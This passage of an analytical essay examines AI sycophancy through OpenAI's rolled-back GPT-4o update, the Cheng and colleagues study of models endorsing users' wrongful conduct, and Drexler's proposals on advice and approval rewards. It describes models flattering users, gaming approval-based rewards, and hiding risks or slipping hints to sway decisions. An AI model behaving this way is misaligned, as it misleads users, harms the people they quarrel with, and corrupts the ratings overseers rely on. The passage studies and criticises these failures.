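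OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because many of its tests relied on the same kind of approval the model had been trained to earn. Ratings from flattered users couldn't serve as an independent check on such a model. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Other behavioural tests generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

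Written criteria did not prevent the failure either. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no test for it that could block a release, and the rule evidently had too little weight in training. A written principle can restrain a model only if someone measures whether the model follows it and gives the result enough weight. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings were good.

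### Flattery and other people's verdicts

One faulty update does not show how common sycophancy is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models' verdicts on users' conduct with human verdicts. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added another experiment. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so the figures describe that generation, not the leading systems of late 2026.

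The researchers used three sets of material and counted how often a model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Material | Number of items | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit quarrels in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | 6,560 | not compared | 47% |

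The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure covers the advice and the Reddit quarrels, according to a summary from Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work. It must be a difference in percentage points, because people's endorsement rate in the quarrels was 0%, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. On general advice, the models therefore endorsed the user in roughly 87% of their explicit verdicts, compared with 39% for people.

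Two features of the method make the numbers look more dramatic than they are. The figure for the quarrels is 0% because the researchers kept only posts in which readers had found against the user. A model could therefore err only in the user's favour, and any such error would count as more endorsement than people gave. The percentages also leave out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% comes to about 670 statements, or a tenth of the total. The researchers report that their findings also held on broader measures that counted implicit support.

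Even so, siding with the user in half of the quarrels that readers had decided against him is a serious failure, and a strange one for systems that predict everyday norms so well. The models were probably trained on many such quarrels, along with readers' verdicts. But a chatbot's training depends on whether people approve of its answers, and the person most likely to rate an answer about a quarrel is the party who asked. The other party, such as the sister who cleared the flat alone, doesn't get to rate it.

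Drexler wanted a model of what people in general think of an act, whereas a reward based on users' ratings models what one person thinks of a reply. A developer could use a model of general opinion to correct the reward, for example by lowering the score of any reply that endorses conduct most people would condemn. The correction would reflect the biases of whoever supplied the judgments about conduct. According to the 2025 version of the study, its human answers, which came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists, probably reflect American norms.

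### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In another, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as leading commercial models.

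| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received non-sycophantic ones. In the live conversations, the two groups differed by about 1 point on a seven-point scale in how strongly they believed they were right, and by about half a point in how willing they were to apologise or make amends. These are moderate effects from a single conversation. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the results do not show how many people later failed to apologise.

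Telling people that a reply came from an AI system did not reduce its influence, and neither did replacing a warm style with neutral wording, so a developer can't solve the problem by making the chatbot sound less friendly. An analysis in the 2025 version found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, which suggests that this omission is a likelier cause than tone.

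The participants nevertheless rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on ratings like these would score the more harmful reply higher, and collecting more such ratings would only reinforce the error.

### Drexler's warnings and his rule for advice

Drexler foresaw much of this in 2019, though not in his discussion of approval models. In his chapter on advice (25.7), he wrote that if developers compete and measure success by demand, "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". He compared such advice to news stories that hold people's attention and are often false. In his chapter on engineering design (26.7), he gave the further example of foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of health, and warned that even giving people what they think they want can turn out badly.

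The GPT-4o update fits this warning closely. Users liked it in trials, OpenAI released it for that reason, and it was bad for some of them. But OpenAI's accounts do not mention competition, so they support the part of the warning about appeal more than the part about rivalry. Drexler also expected seductive systems to win only where there were no effective counter-pressures. OpenAI rolled the update back within days, but the flattery was unusually obvious, and a milder version might have stayed in place.

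Drexler also proposed a remedy. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI service whether to open a second branch. If the service is optimised for the results of its advice, and rejected advice achieves nothing, then

expected result = P(she accepts) × value if she accepts

The service has a sound plan worth 10. If it describes the risks candidly, the client has a 50% chance of accepting, for an expected result of 5. If it hides the risks, the chance rises to 90% and the expected result to 9. A flashier plan worth only 6, which she would accept 95% of the time, has an expected result of 5.7, also higher than that of the better plan described candidly. Optimising for results thus rewards manipulation, even when the service aims to serve the client's interests.

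Under Drexler's rule (25.5), the service optimises only for the value a plan would have if she accepted it. The sound plan then scores 10 whether or not the service hides the risks, and the flashy plan scores 6. The service therefore recommends the sound plan, and pushing her to accept it would not raise the score. Drexler adds that the service should offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to her.

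The loan experiment offers some indirect support. The model slipped hints into its summaries when its reward depended on the resulting decision, but not when the reward depended on whether a summary looked useful before the decision. The second reward is not quite Drexler's rule, and the experiment did not involve human clients.

The rule removes the reward for hiding the risks but doesn't reward disclosing them, since both descriptions score 10, so honesty has to come from another part of the training. The rule can also go wrong when developers estimate a plan's value from the clients who accepted it. Advice worded to put off everyone except experienced shopkeepers would seem to produce excellent results, because experienced shopkeepers do well anyway. Training would then reward the service for influencing who accepts. Developers could avoid this by estimating how a plan would turn out for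 the particular client, but that is harder than counting successes.

The greatest difficulty is measuring the value at all. A chatbot's developer learns within seconds whether a user liked a reply, but seldom learns whether he made up with his sister or his business's second branch survived. Thumbs-up ratings are much closer to measuring acceptance than results. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what Drexler described. But satisfaction is still the user's own opinion, and he may stay satisfied for years after a chatbot convinces him that he was right.

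### Feedback loops that pass through users

Drexler wanted developers to separate a system's development from its use (I.8), but also to learn from users' responses to systems deployed at scale (23.8). Each user would then encounter fewer errors, because other users would already have reported most of them.

The two recommendations are compatible in engineering terms, and OpenAI followed both. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, training and testing a new version each time before release. The model in use did not rewrite itself or change the standard its developers judged it by.

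A perverse loop can still form. A model flatters its users, they rate the flattery highly, developers train the next version on those ratings, and that version flatters them more. The separation does not prevent this, because no step involves self-modification. The model in use can't change the reward directly, but its answers affect the ratings that developers use to build the next reward. Cheng and colleagues warn of such a loop, in which training and engagement metrics both reinforce sycophancy. Their experiments show the incentive for it, but they did not follow a model through successive rounds of training.

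Drexler's argument for learning at scale assumes that users recognise errors. This assumption holds for a driverless car that brakes too hard, because passengers notice and complain, but it holds poorly for flattery, which users experience as a good answer. Centralised learning then spreads the error to everyone instead of correcting it.

Separation did help OpenAI in other ways. It gave expert testers a chance to notice that something was wrong before release, although the company overruled them. It also preserved an earlier version, which the company fully returned to in about 24 hours. If the model had been learning continuously from each conversation, there might have been no clean version to restore.

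Developers could keep these advantages and weaken the loop by using ratings more selectively. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so negative ratings can direct human reviewers to possible faults without serving as a reward. Positive ratings on personal advice should get the least weight, because the user's pleasure is a poor guide to the quality of that advice. A reward model that stays fixed while developers check it against outside judgments would be closer to what Drexler had in mind than one they keep updating from the reactions of the people it is meant to protect.

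Some developers instead train a model on its own grades of its answers, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V4. The grader keeps changing during this training. This happens before release, so it is consistent with Drexler's separation of development from use, but the approval model is no longer insulated from the system whose behaviour it is supposed to correct.

Claim 8 is partly met. Keeping released models fixed makes them easier to test and withdraw, but it does not stop the feedback loops that run through training and users' ratings.
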